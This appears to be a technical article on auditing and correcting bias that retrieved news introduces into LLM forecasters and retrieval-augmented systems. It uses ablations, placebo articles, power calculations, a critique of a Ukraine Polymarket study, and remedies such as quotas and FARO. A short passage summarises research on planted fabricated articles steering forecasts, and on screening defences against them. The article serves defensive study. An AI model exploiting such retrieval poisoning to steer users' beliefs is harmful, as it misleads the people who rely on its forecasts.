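An auditor should choose the questions before running any tests, because choosing them afterwards makes it easy to keep only those where the news had a dramatic effect. The list should include questions on the subject where the auditor suspects bias and, for comparison, questions on another subject.

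Each question also needs an outside reference, such as the eventual outcome or a market price, to show whether the shift was an improvement. If news raises a forecast from 10% to 14%, the shift is four percentage points whether or not the new forecast is more accurate. Outcomes are the fairest standard, but each one is only yes or no, so it takes many questions to detect a small bias. A market gives a probability for every question, but traders read the news too and may share its bias.

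For each run, the system should save the model version, the queries, every page the search returned, the pages the filter discarded and the summaries. The auditor can then change one input and hold the rest fixed. Without this record, a second search might return different articles, and the auditor couldn't tell whether those articles or the deliberate change altered the answer. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends replaying forecasts against a frozen collection of documents, but adds that researchers still need to check whether the results match live performance.

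A frozen collection also helps keep out articles published after the forecast date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists such leaks as one of two main reasons to distrust reported accuracy. In an audit, a leaked article makes retrieval look more useful than it would be for questions about events that haven't happened yet.

### With and without documents

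The model then answers every question without documents. This baseline is useful only if the model doesn't already know the outcomes, which is hard to test. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that read central banks' statements, points out that comparing a model's score with chance assumes that a model that doesn't know the outcomes would guess at random. If 95% of the events on a list didn't happen, a model could score 95% by always answering No. The study instead compares versions of one model whose training data ended at different dates, to see whether each does better on events its training could have covered.

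Next, the auditor adds one input at a time. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models with no context, with news sources only, with market data only, and with both. On average, adding sources improved the Brier score. Comparing all four versions also shows whether news still helps when the model already has market data.

Removing one article at a time shows which articles affected a forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* did this for 354 questions, producing 1,303 altered prompts, and reran the original prompts as a control. The forecast moved by more than five points in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the model's written reasoning changed no more than it did between ordinary reruns, so reading the reasoning is not a reliable way to tell which articles mattered. The 23% may be somewhat too high, because each forecast averaged only three answers and some of the five-point moves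 were probably chance.

This method can miss the effect of articles that repeat each other. Suppose two articles carry the same agency report, and the report raised a forecast from 20% to 40%. Removing only one article might leave the forecast at 40%, so neither would seem to have had an effect. The auditor should therefore also remove articles that share an origin as a group.

Some effects of sources don't depend on any particular passage. Geng and colleagues gave Grok 4 three conservative works and asked about ten political topics. When they blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each topic, the share of answers that shifted stayed at 90%. They suggest the shift came from the works' overall framing.

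### Noise, placebo articles and inverted questions

A model may answer differently when it gets the same input twice. Lu and Zhang ran one of their small models twice, changing only the random seed. Its forecasts moved by an average of six percentage points, up or down, and 12% of them crossed 50%.

An audit that reported only the size of each move would show a six-point effect even for documents that did nothing. Averaging the signed moves cancels most of the noise. If the noise is roughly normal, an average move of six points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.5. The average signed move over 65 questions would then have a standard error of 7.5 / √65, or 0.9 points. Running each version four times and averaging the answers would halve that error.

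*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this comparison of a model with itself as a standard check, along with changes known to have an effect. In a forecasting audit, such a change could be an official announcement that settles the question. If the forecast barely moves, the announcement may never have reached the model. The researchers also decided in advance how small a gap would count as no difference, which prevents an auditor from choosing a convenient threshold later.

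Lu and Zhang's placebo articles raised forecasts even though they were balanced, so the auditor should also run a version with placebo articles that match the real ones in number and length. If news raises the average forecast by eight points and the placebo articles raise it by five, the content of the news accounts for the other three. Articles on an unrelated subject would show how much of the five points came from the extra text alone.

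The auditor should also ask each question in its opposite form. If a model gives a ceasefire a 30% chance of collapsing and an 85% chance of holding, the two forecasts add up to 115%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran this check on a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search. On prediction-market questions, the average squared gap between the sum and 1 was 0.077, or a typical gap of 28 percentage points. On questions about regularly updated data, such as economic statistics, it was 0.016, or about 13 points.

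The forecaster handled each form of the question separately, so different searches may have caused part of the gap. An auditor can check this by running both forms again with the same saved documents. If the gap disappears, the searches caused it, but if it remains, the model is reacting to the wording of the question.

### Counting questions instead of answers

Anything unusual about a question affects every forecast on it, so ten forecasts on one question aren't ten independent tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test.

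Suppose an auditor asks n questions K times each. Let V be the variance between questions and W the variance between repeated answers to the same question. The error variance of the overall average is

(V + W / K) / n.

Repeating each question more times reduces only the variance among answers to the same question (W), while adding questions also reduces the variance between questions (V). In Miller's example, W is twice V, so going from one answer per question to four halves the total variance, but even unlimited repeats would cut it by only two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this noise, since that can change the model's average answer.

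Comparing forecasts for the same question also makes the test more sensitive. Forecasts may range from 2% to 90% across questions, while news moves each one by only a few points. Subtracting each question's forecast without news from its forecast with news removes the large differences between questions.

The choice of prompt and judge adds further error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in two applications, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that accounted for these choices. An auditor who uses a model to rate articles should therefore try several judge models and prompt wordings. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can handle the grouped errors and estimate how many questions a test needs.

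### An audit of news about Ukraine

Khandoga and colleagues carried out most of these steps on 111 Ukraine-related Polymarket markets. Sixty-five were territorial, such as whether one side would control a town by a given date, and 46 were diplomatic, about topics such as negotiations and sanctions. On about eight dates for each market, models predicted its price between six hours and seven days later. The researchers collected about 93,000 predictions from four models under five conditions.

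| Condition | What the model received |
|---|---|
| A | A description of the market and its current price data |
| B | A, plus a price chart |
| C | A, plus English-language news |
| D | A, plus the chart, English-language news, a war map and comments by Polymarket traders |
| D with Ukrainian sources | D, plus Ukrainian military reports, defence news and posts by military bloggers |

The English collection had 16,457 articles, 89% of them from Western media, and no Ukrainian-language analysis.

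Three of the models finished training before the markets resolved. The next table shows, in percentage points, how far their predictions on territorial questions were above the actual price seven days later. A positive number means the model leaned towards Russian capture compared with the market.

| Model | A | D | D with Ukrainian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 | +2.3 | +2.0 |
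| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.0 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
| Average | +2.0 | +3.4 | +3.2 |

The rise from A to D was statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, even after correcting for eight tests, but not for Flash. The average rise grew with the length of the forecast, from 0.1 points at six hours to 0.8 at three days and 1.4 at seven. When the English material moved a prediction towards capture, the move was wrong 64–72% of the time, depending on the model.

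The diplomatic questions served as a comparison. English material didn't make predictions on these questions worse, and Flash's improved slightly. This makes it less likely that extra text alone caused the territorial shift, but the comparison doesn't replace placebo articles, which none of the five conditions included. The Ukrainian military sources increased the error on diplomatic questions by about 6% for both Gemini models.

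The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was a control whose training data extended past the dates when the markets resolved. Without news, its predictions leaned towards capture by only 0.35 points, and its error was 10.4% lower than that of predicting no change in price. But when English material moved its predictions towards capture, the move was wrong 72% of the time. The researchers conclude that the text was mainly at fault, since training data that covered the outcomes hadn't prevented the error.

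### Belief as a weighted average

Khandoga and colleagues describe the effect of the sources with a simple formula. Each probability becomes a score, which is the logarithm of its odds. If μ is the model's score without the extra material and xₑ is the score that source group e implies, the new score is

g = (λ₀μ + Σλₑxₑ) / (λ₀ + Σλₑ).

The weights λ show how strongly the model relies on its own view and on each group of sources. Suppose a model's own view is that a town has a 10% chance of being captured, and this view has a weight of 3. English sources imply a 25% chance and Ukrainian sources imply 5%, and each group has a weight of 1. The model's answer is 13% after it reads the English sources and 11% after it reads both groups.

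The model's answer is an average, so adding Ukrainian sources lowers it only if they imply a probability below the current answer. The paper states that they must lower it whenever they lean less towards capture than the English sources do. But if the Ukrainian sources implied 20% instead of 5%, they would still lean less towards capture than the English sources, and the answer would rise from 13% to 14%. An auditor therefore can't predict the effect of adding a source just by comparing it with the sources already there.

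The formula also differs from Bayes' rule. Two independent sources that each favour capture should raise the probability further than either would alone, but a weighted average cannot exceed its highest component. Khandoga and colleagues present the formula as an idealization, and it is more useful for explaining the comparison than for predicting a model's answer.

### How well the Ukrainian result holds up

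The researchers found that Polymarket's prices overestimated Russian capture by 3.5 points compared with the outcomes. With English material, the models' estimates were 3.4 points above those prices, so they were probably about seven points above the outcomes. The researchers write that English material brought the models close to the market's overestimate, but the two figures have different baselines.

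The market's bias is uncertain because only 3 of the 65 territorial markets resolved Yes. If each market counts equally, two more captures would have raised the actual rate by 3.1 points and removed most of the apparent bias. Market prices can't resolve this uncertainty, but they can still be used as a reference to measure the 1.4-point rise between conditions, because any error in them is the same in both conditions and cancels out.

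The study measured the models' beliefs about prices, which may differ from their beliefs about the war. A model might raise its price prediction because it expects traders to react to alarming news, even if it doesn't think the town will fall.

The finding that 64–72% of pushes towards capture were wrong is weaker than it looks, because the 50% error rate assumed for chance is probably too low. Nearly all the towns stayed uncaptured, so prices probably fell more often than they rose. If prices fell in 70% of cases, a model that raised its predictions at random would be wrong 70% of the time. That could also explain why the control model had the same error rate as the others. A fairer test would compare the error rate with how often prices fell.

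The reported p-value for this test, below one in a million for every model, also can't come from counting each of the 65 markets once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pushes were right 36% of the time, and 24 correct out of 65 would give a p-value of about 0.05. The test must have treated many predictions from the same markets as independent.

The researchers also inverted the questions, asking whether Russia would fail to capture a town, but comparing these answers with the originals didn't settle the matter either. Under condition D, the control model's contradictions split 47 to 1, mostly because it lowered the chance of capture when asked about capture and the chance of failure when asked about failure. The researchers attribute this to English military reporting being stronger evidence against failure than for capture. However, a model that tends to lower the probability of whatever event the question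 names would produce the same pattern.

Condition D also included material other than news. The next table compares each model's error on territorial questions with the error from assuming the price won't change. Negative numbers mean the model's error was smaller.

| Model | A | C (news only) | D | D with Ukrainian sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −5.3% | −1.6% | +1.0% | −1.8% |
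| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.5% | +5.9% | +15.5% | +12.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | +12.9% | +16.9% | +19.4% | +15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (control) | −10.4% | −9.6% | −9.4% | Not tested |

News alone accounts for about 60% of the accuracy lost between A and D for Flash and GPT-5-mini, but only 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rest of the loss came with the chart, the map and the traders' comments. The control model lost very little accuracy, which suggests that knowing the outcomes protected it from most of the harm.

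The three other models lost accuracy between A and D, but none of the losses was significant after correction for multiple tests. The improvement from Ukrainian sources was not significant either when the researchers tested it by market (p = 0.10 to 0.37). Those sources reduced the error in 37 of 65 markets for Flash and 32 of 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Squared bias made up only 2–9% of the squared error. At 9%, a model with a bias of 3.4 points would have a typical error of about 11 points, and removing the bias entirely would reduce that typical error by only about 5%.

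The best-supported result is therefore only that a bundle of English-language material raised two models' predictions of the price of Russian capture by 1.4 and 2.4 points at seven days. The study is much less conclusive about how much of this increase came from the news articles, or how far Ukrainian sources can correct it.

### How many questions an audit needs

The number of questions depends on how large the average shift is compared with how much the shift varies from question to question. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives an effect size, d. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level, an audit needs about

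n = 7.85 / d²

questions. With 65 markets, Khandoga and colleagues could reliably detect an effect of 0.35 or more. The effect sizes for the shift from A to D were 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.36 for GPT-5-mini and 0.19 for Flash. Detecting an effect as small as Flash's would have taken about 215 markets.

Dividing each model's average shift by its effect size gives a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 5 points, so the table assumes 4. The last column applies the researchers' correction for eight tests.

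| Average shift to detect | Questions for one test | Questions for eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 32 | 52 |
| 1 point | 126 | 205 |
| 0.5 points | 503 | 819 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many questions. Ukrainian sources lowered the average lean by about 0.2 points, so an audit might need thousands of questions to measure that effect, unless the effect varied much less between questions. An auditor with fifty questions can look for a two-point bias, but shouldn't conclude that there is no one-point bias just because the audit didn't find one.

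Asking the same questions on more dates helps, but with diminishing returns. GPT-5-mini's predictions on the same market had a correlation of 0.141. By the formula for reports that share a source, eight such predictions are equivalent to about four independent ones, and adding more dates could never raise that above about seven. Flash's correlation was only 0.008, so its eight predictions were equivalent to 7.6 independent ones.

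### Why similar wording doesn't prove a similar belief

Some studies measure influence by comparing the words of an answer with those of its sources. Khandoga and colleagues applied a simple version of this method to 444 pieces of reasoning from condition D. The phrase "advance into" appeared 77 times near Russia and never near Ukraine. The models also considered, 60 times, what would happen "if Russia succeeds", but never did the same for Ukraine.

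This fits the idea that the news presents Russia as the side that acts. But questions about Russian captures prompt such phrases anyway, and without matching counts from condition A, nobody can tell how much the news added. The control model wrote 37 of the 60 passages about Russian success, although it leaned the least towards capture without news.

Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, used a more elaborate measure. They collected 1,117 academic articles on COVID-19, some promoting treatments that health agencies hadn't approved, such as hydroxychloroquine. Software grouped word pairs that tended to appear in the same articles, and experts interpreted the groups as discourses. One discourse endorsed disputed drugs, for example, and another discussed the pandemic's effects on mental health.

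Four models answered questions with and without passages from these articles. Retrieval raised the average cosine similarity between the answers and the articles endorsing disputed drugs from 0.80 to 0.87, and between the answers and the mental health articles from 0.73 to 0.83. For a group of articles about research ethics, the similarity stayed at 0.78.

A higher similarity score with articles endorsing disputed drugs doesn't guarantee more support for a drug. Without retrieval, Gemini 2.0's answers had a similarity of 0.81 to those articles, yet an answer printed in the paper from that setting firmly rejects hydroxychloroquine. When the prompt described the discourse and told Gemini to reflect it, again without retrieval, the score was lower, at 0.75, but the printed answer supported the drug. The scores pool many answers, so they don't describe these two in particular.

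Two opposite claims can have a high cosine similarity because they can use nearly the same words. Compare "the drug reduces mortality in hospital patients" with "the drug does not reduce mortality in hospital patients". If the software counts "drug", "reduce", "mortality", "hospital", "patient" and "not", the first sentence contains five of these words and the second contains all six, so their cosine similarity is 5 / √(5 × 6), or about 0.91.

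The instructions may also have contributed to the increase. The ordinary retrieval prompt told models to use only the retrieved passages, so a model that followed this instruction would repeat the passages' vocabulary regardless of what it would have answered without them.

In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Answers with retrieval were again closer to the articles than answers without it. They were usually least similar to the articles at the lowest temperature, but the differences between temperatures were small. The researchers acknowledge that similarity measures may be insufficient and that people may need to check the answers.

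Measures of wording can help an auditor find answers to examine more closely, but to find out whether a belief has changed, the auditor should ask the system about it directly, for example by asking how probable it is that hydroxychloroquine reduces deaths.

### Beliefs that outlast the articles

An ablation usually measures an article's effect while the article is still in the context, but the article can also affect later work through an agent's notes. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that when a later result contradicts a saved conclusion, the agent may need observations that its notes left out.

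*Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the problem mathematically. If h is everything the agent has read and m is the notes it kept, its later belief depends on m, and averages over every history that could have produced the same notes:

P(event | m) = Σ P(event | h) P(h | m).

Suppose an agent's notes contain only "violations reported near the border". The notes could summarize sources that supported a 10% chance of the ceasefire collapsing or sources that supported a 60% chance. If both are equally likely, the best estimate from the notes is 35%, even if the agent once had good grounds for 10%.

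*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that an outdated memory could affect an agent's answer even when the agent recognized the newer one. In a related case, an agent remembered that a user generally preferred one model for summarizing reports, and it recommended that model again even though it acknowledged that another was better with the numbers in financial documents.

Geng and colleagues measured the shifts from reading news immediately afterwards and list how long they last as an open question. They found that reading conservative works for longer generally produced larger shifts, while progressive works tended to have their effect early or not at all.

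*Drift No More?* (2025) offers some evidence that such changes don't keep growing. It found that models' divergence over long conversations levelled off, and that reminding them of the goal reduced it. But the study measured whether models stayed on task, not whether they kept a belief from an article.

An auditor can test whether the articles an agent reads have a lasting effect by giving two copies of the agent the same work and adding a one-sided set of articles to only one copy's reading. After the software removes the articles, both copies answer the same questions immediately, again after several unrelated tasks, and again after reading a correction. Any remaining difference larger than the usual variation between two copies given the same reading must come from what the agent saved.

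The test should include actions as well as answers. In Geng and colleagues' study, 1.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted after it did its own research, compared with 9.9% of its choices in practical tasks.

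## Reducing the distortion and what each remedy costs

After finding a bias in an audit, a developer can change one part of the system and repeat the audit. The developer should also check for side effects, because a remedy can slow the system down, discard useful news or worsen forecasts on other subjects.

### Adding sources from outside the usual corpus

If the usual publishers neglect a subject, the missing information has to come from other sources, such as local newspapers or specialist reports. The evidence that this helps forecasts is modest. In the Ukraine audit by Khandoga and colleagues, Ukrainian military sources reduced the lean only slightly and made some diplomatic forecasts worse.

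The added articles may also never reach the model. Suppose a corpus has 4,900 articles on a subject and a developer adds 100 from local outlets. If the new articles rank about as well as the old ones, a context that holds fifteen articles will include an average of 0.3 new ones. The developer can search the new collection separately and reserve three of the fifteen places for it, but this displaces three other articles. The developer can check whether the new articles reach the model by logging what enters the context.

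A wider search can also bring in old news. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model made better forecasts with articles from the news service AskNews than with those from Perplexity, mostly because the AskNews articles were more recent. Perplexity sometimes returned articles that were several years old, which often confused the model even when the prompt included their dates.

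### Looking for evidence against the leading answer

A developer can also tell an agent to look for evidence against its own answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this instruction with small collections of very short documents about fictional people and events. Equal numbers of documents supported the right answer and a wrong one. The user suggested the wrong answer and asked the agent to check it.

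The suggestion reduced accuracy in six of the nine models with usable results. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell the most, by 43.5 percentage points, and the share of its runs in which a search returned any document for the right answer fell by 55.5 points.

The researchers then told the agents to search explicitly for evidence against their leading hypothesis. The share of runs in which Qwen3-Next opened such evidence rose by 22.5 points, and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although it opened opposing evidence about as often as before. MiniMax M2.5's share of runs with opposing evidence rose by 7.0 points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

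*Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes bias in selecting evidence from bias in interpreting it. Opposed queries address only the first, so the number of opposing articles an agent reads is a poor measure of success. If an agent reads more of them without becoming more accurate, further searches probably won't help.

The main drawbacks are the extra searches and the context space that the opposing articles take up. In forecasting, this remedy also produces the artificial even split described earlier, so the system still needs a neutral query.

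### Making the top results more varied

Search engines often reduce repetition with a method called maximal marginal relevance, or MMR. It chooses documents one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

λ × (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the closest document already chosen).

The setting λ determines how much relevance counts compared with variety. In the earlier example with three-number vectors, the speculative article had a similarity of 0.96 to the ceasefire question, the table of past ceasefires had 0.67, and their similarity to each other was 0.73. Suppose the system has already chosen the speculative article and an exact copy is also available. With λ at 0.5, the copy scores −0.02 and the table −0.03, so the system picks the copy. With λ at 0.4, the copy scores −0.22 and the table −0.17, so it picks the table.

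MMR compares content, so it can still choose five differently worded articles that all favour the same side. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed quota instead. A small classifier labels the top 20 results as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the system keeps two supporting, two opposing and one neutral. If a category runs short, the system looks as far down as the 50th result.

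The researchers used 210 contested policy questions and made the collection lean one way by adding accurate but one-sided documents. On an average topic, the added documents were about 19% of the argument documents. Each answer scored +1 if it supported the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The table shows the average scores.

| How the system chose five documents | Collection leaning in favour | Collection leaning against |
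|---|---|---|
| Top five results | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five, with a prompt to weigh both sides | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Random five from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| MMR | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Quota, with the prompt | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The quota clearly beat MMR when the collection leaned against the proposals, but the difference when it leaned in favor could be due to chance. The prompt did little on its own, since it couldn't supply the missing arguments.

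Classifying 20 documents took nearly a second on an ordinary processor and 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time needed to write the answer. A model rated how well the answers covered the arguments. With the original collection, the quota and prompt together raised this rating from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while accuracy ratings hardly changed.

The quota fails when a category is empty or the classifier mislabels an article. For a question about selling birth control over the counter, the top 50 results included no neutral document, so the system used a third supporting one. For a question about electronic voting machines, the classifier labelled two articles as opposed because they harshly criticised online voting, although both supported the machines. The supposedly balanced set therefore contained four supporting articles and no opposing ones. At least one of the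 five labels was wrong for 30% of questions in one collection and 23% in the other, so developers should have people check a sample of the labels.

### Offsetting a lean in the model

A model with a lean of its own can give one-sided answers even when the documents it retrieves are perfectly balanced. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) correct for this with a method called FARO. They gave four small open models 200 political questions, each with a choice between a liberal and a conservative answer. They measured lean as the share of conservative answers minus the share of liberal ones, so it ranges from −1 (all liberal) to 1 (all conservative).

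FARO begins by sorting the documents into liberal and conservative groups. If position p in the context has a probability m of containing a conservative document, its expected lean is Eₚ = 2m − 1. The researchers run the model with many combinations of these leans and fit the equation

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + b.

Here R is the lean of the answers, each weight w measures how strongly the model follows the document in that position, and b is the lean that remains when the documents are balanced. The software then looks for the most relevant set of documents that keeps the predicted R between −0.1 and 0.1.

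Suppose a model reads two documents, with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, and b is −0.3. With balanced documents, the answers would lean by −0.3. The developer could bring R to zero by setting both E₁ and E₂ to 0.5, since 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. Then m is 0.75, so three-quarters of the documents would have to be conservative for the answers to split evenly. If b were −0.7, the answers would still lean by −0.1 even if every document were conservative.

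For each question, the software adjusts the documents' relevance scores in proportion to each position's weight. Suppose it adds 0.1 times the weight to conservative documents' scores and subtracts it from liberal ones. A liberal document with a relevance of 0.90 would then score 0.86 in the first position and 0.88 in the second, while a conservative document with a relevance of 0.85 would score 0.89 and 0.87. The best arrangement puts the conservative document first. The software tries 81 sizes of adjustment and keeps the most relevant result that meets the limit.

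Zhao and his co-authors also tested questions that offered a man and a woman as possible answers. The table shows the leans with five documents, where −1 means that every answer was a man. A relevance of 1 means that the system kept the five most relevant of 20 candidates, and 0 means that it kept the five least relevant.

| Model | Political lean, before and after | Relevance | Gender lean, before and after | Relevance |
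|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.25, +0.04 | 0.999 | −0.66, −0.13 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14, −0.13 | 1.000 | −0.42, −0.25 | 0.972 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.37, +0.08 | 0.893 | −0.50, −0.15 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.42, −0.04 | 0.877 | −0.48, −0.09 | 0.953 |

The equation predicted a lean within 0.1 of zero in every case, but four of the eight measured results fell outside that range. A gap between the predicted and measured lean is the main sign of failure. Gemma had the largest gap, perhaps because it often refused to answer. Each refusal scores zero, so a model that refused every question would look perfectly balanced.

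Choosing the documents for all the questions took less than half a second. Fitting the equation takes much more computation. With five positions and three possible leans for each, there are 243 combinations, and running 200 questions under each one requires 48,600 answers. A developer has to repeat this for every model because the weights differ.

*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) offsets the language model's lean by retraining the embedding model. In the political test, the embedding model was trained to place questions closer to conservative documents than to liberal ones. The lean of the answers changed roughly in proportion to that of the retrieved documents. To split the answers evenly, the share of conservative documents had to exceed the share of liberal ones by 4 percentage points with Llama 405B, but by 53 points with Mistral 7B.

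The retrained embedding models were nearly as good at ordinary searches as the originals. In the worst case, a standard measure of the first result's quality fell from 0.526 to 0.481. But some language models leaned so strongly and followed the documents so little that no amount of retraining the embedding models could balance their answers. A developer who switches language models would also have to find the right setting again.

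Both methods aim for an even split of answers, so neither can be used unchanged for forecasting. The developer would have to aim for forecasts with an average error of zero, which requires many questions on the subject with known outcomes.

The order of the documents can matter too. Xiao and Yu found that when agents had only three steps for searching and reading, listing a document supporting the wrong answer above one supporting the right answer increased wrong answers in nine of ten models, by 8 to 66 points. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, order made no detectable difference in nine of the ten. The two tests differed in other ways, but they suggest that a developer with only a few short documents should give the model all of them.

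### Base rates in the data and in the prompt

Records and statistics can supply what news articles leave out, and nobody has to decide which side they favour. In the Ukraine audit, the three models whose training ended before the outcomes were known predicted prices better with a price chart alone than with the full set of English material. A price chart is unusually useful for predicting a price, so other kinds of data may help less.

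Figures also need checking. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a forecasting prompt with a warning that two reputable sources put Ukrainian debt at 1.84 billion and 7 billion hryvnias because they define it differently. A base rate can also be less precise than it looks. If 8 of 40 similar truces collapsed, the rate is 20%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 35%. If slightly redefining "similar" changes the rate a lot, the model should receive the range instead of a single figure.

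The same prompt includes instructions to consider base rates and to give extra weight to the status quo. For events with few precedents, the advice is to rely more on the details of the case. Adding instructions like these takes almost no effort or compute. The cautious forecaster that Lu and Zhang tested had similar instructions and did much better than the ordinary version, though stricter filtering may account for some of that.

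A prompt meant to lower a model's forecasts can lower them too much. Suppose a model forecasts 40% on every question and a new prompt lowers this to 25%. If 15% of the events happen, the expected Brier score improves from 0.19 to 0.14. If half of them happen, it worsens from 0.26 to 0.31. When the average forecast is below the share of events that happened, that is a sign the prompt has overcorrected.

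The test questions also need to include enough events that happened. Khandoga and colleagues found that ignoring every prediction of a rising chance of capture made all three models more accurate than assuming no change in price. But so few of the territorial markets resolved Yes that ignoring those predictions could rarely have been wrong.

### A separate forecast from each document

A system can also ask for one forecast per document and take the median, so neither a few misleading articles nor the number of articles can dominate the answer. This method improved the score of Lu and Zhang's ordinary small model, although they also included one forecast made without any document.

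Suppose five articles produce forecasts of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.70. The median is 0.15 and the mean is 0.33.

| Method | Forecast | Brier score if the event doesn't happen | Brier score if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Mean | 0.334 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The median has the better expected score if the true chance is below about 24%. That would be likely if the two high forecasts came from copies of one mistaken report.

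But suppose the question is whether a ceasefire will collapse. The three low forecasts come from last week's articles about a quiet border, and the two high ones come from this morning's articles by separate reporters who saw tanks crossing it. The two outlying articles are right, but the median is 0.15 and would stay there even if both high forecasts rose to 0.99. If the high forecasts stayed the same but a third report from this morning replaced one of the old articles and produced a forecast of 0.65, the median would jump to 0.60.

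The method also can't add up evidence. Suppose the base rate is 20% and five independent articles each have a likelihood ratio of 2. Each article alone justifies a forecast of 33%, so the median and mean of the five forecasts are also 33%. Together, the articles multiply the odds by 32 and justify a forecast of 89%. Separate forecasts are therefore most useful for a model that gives too much weight to each extra article, and could make forecasts worse for a model that weighs the articles better.

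With fifteen documents, the system makes one forecast from each and one without any, so sixteen forecasts instead of one, although each prompt is shorter. It is safer to use these forecasts as a warning. If their median is far from the forecast based on all the documents together, the system can check whether the articles behind the outlying forecasts are newer than the rest and whether they share an origin.

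### Screening out doubtful passages

Some systems ask a model to judge whether each retrieved passage is fabricated, and remove those that seem to be. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, mainly studied planted false articles, but they also measured the drawbacks of this filtering when none had been planted. They also tested dividing the news archive into eight parts, making a forecast from each and taking the median. Both methods reduced the influence of planted articles but didn't eliminate it.

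The ordinary-day test of the two protections together used 80 stock-market questions and three models. Each decision was a forecast that a price would rise, fall, or move too little to act on.

| With no false articles present | Eight forecasts, no protection | Both protections |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that differed from the unprotected system's first run | 9% (on a second run) | 29% |
| Forecasts of too small a move to act on | 62% | 76% |
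| Genuine passages discarded | None | 39% |
| Model calls per forecast | 8 | 48 |

The system made 40 calls to judge passages and eight to forecast, while a simple forecaster would have made one call in total. The protections probably account for about 20 percentage points of the 29% of decisions that changed, since 9% changed on a plain re-run. Zhang and Stadie found no clear change in accuracy, but short-term stock movements are so noisy that the test could easily have missed a small change.

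In a test of screening alone, the model removed 34% of genuine passages overall and 47% of genuine articles chosen because they reported fresh news. A model doesn't know about events after its training, so a surprising true story can look invented. Dividing the archive also reduced the response to genuine fresh news, by about a third. This method requires control of the search index, which a system that searches the open web doesn't have.

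A developer can detect this failure by running the screen on recent articles that later proved correct and counting how many it removes. If it removes many, the developer could keep the information in the context by labelling doubtful passages, for example as "one source, not yet confirmed", instead of deleting them.

Restricting the search to known publishers does less harm to accuracy. When Lu and Zhang kept only the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in their corpus, the Brier score barely changed, from 0.250 to 0.248. Instructions to count each source once need more care because they can greatly reduce the accuracy of a model that already weighs reports correctly.

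### Showing users the sources and the spread of answers

A single probability can hide a conflict between sources even when the model's explanation mentions it. Zhang and Stadie gave models pairs of opposing articles written for the test. The models' explanations mentioned the conflict in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 explanations hedged about the direction of the forecast.

For the five ceasefire articles, an interface could display "The forecast is 15%. Three articles from last week suggest 10–15%, and two from this morning suggest 60–70%." With the dates and links, a user could see that the high forecasts came from newer reports. This adds little work if the system has already made the separate forecasts. Asking the model for a range may also improve its forecasts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that asking for a range before the final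 probability worked slightly better than asking for a number and a confidence level.

A narrow spread between forecasts can falsely reassure users, because five copies of one report will produce similar forecasts. The display should therefore count original sources as well as articles. When the spread is wide, users may pick whichever end of the range they already believed.

None of these studies tested whether people judge better when they see the spread. A developer could show some users only the final number and others the full display, ask both groups for their own forecasts, and compare the Brier scores. If the scores are the same, the display may still make the system more transparent, but it isn't correcting users' beliefs.

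### What balance should mean

Several of these remedies aim for balance, but people use that word for at least three different goals.

Giving two sides equal space makes the most sense for disputes about values. If someone asks whether a city should limit its growth, a good answer explains the best arguments on each side, regardless of how many articles support each side. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues chose political questions without a single right answer, and they warn that an even split isn't a suitable goal for questions in general.

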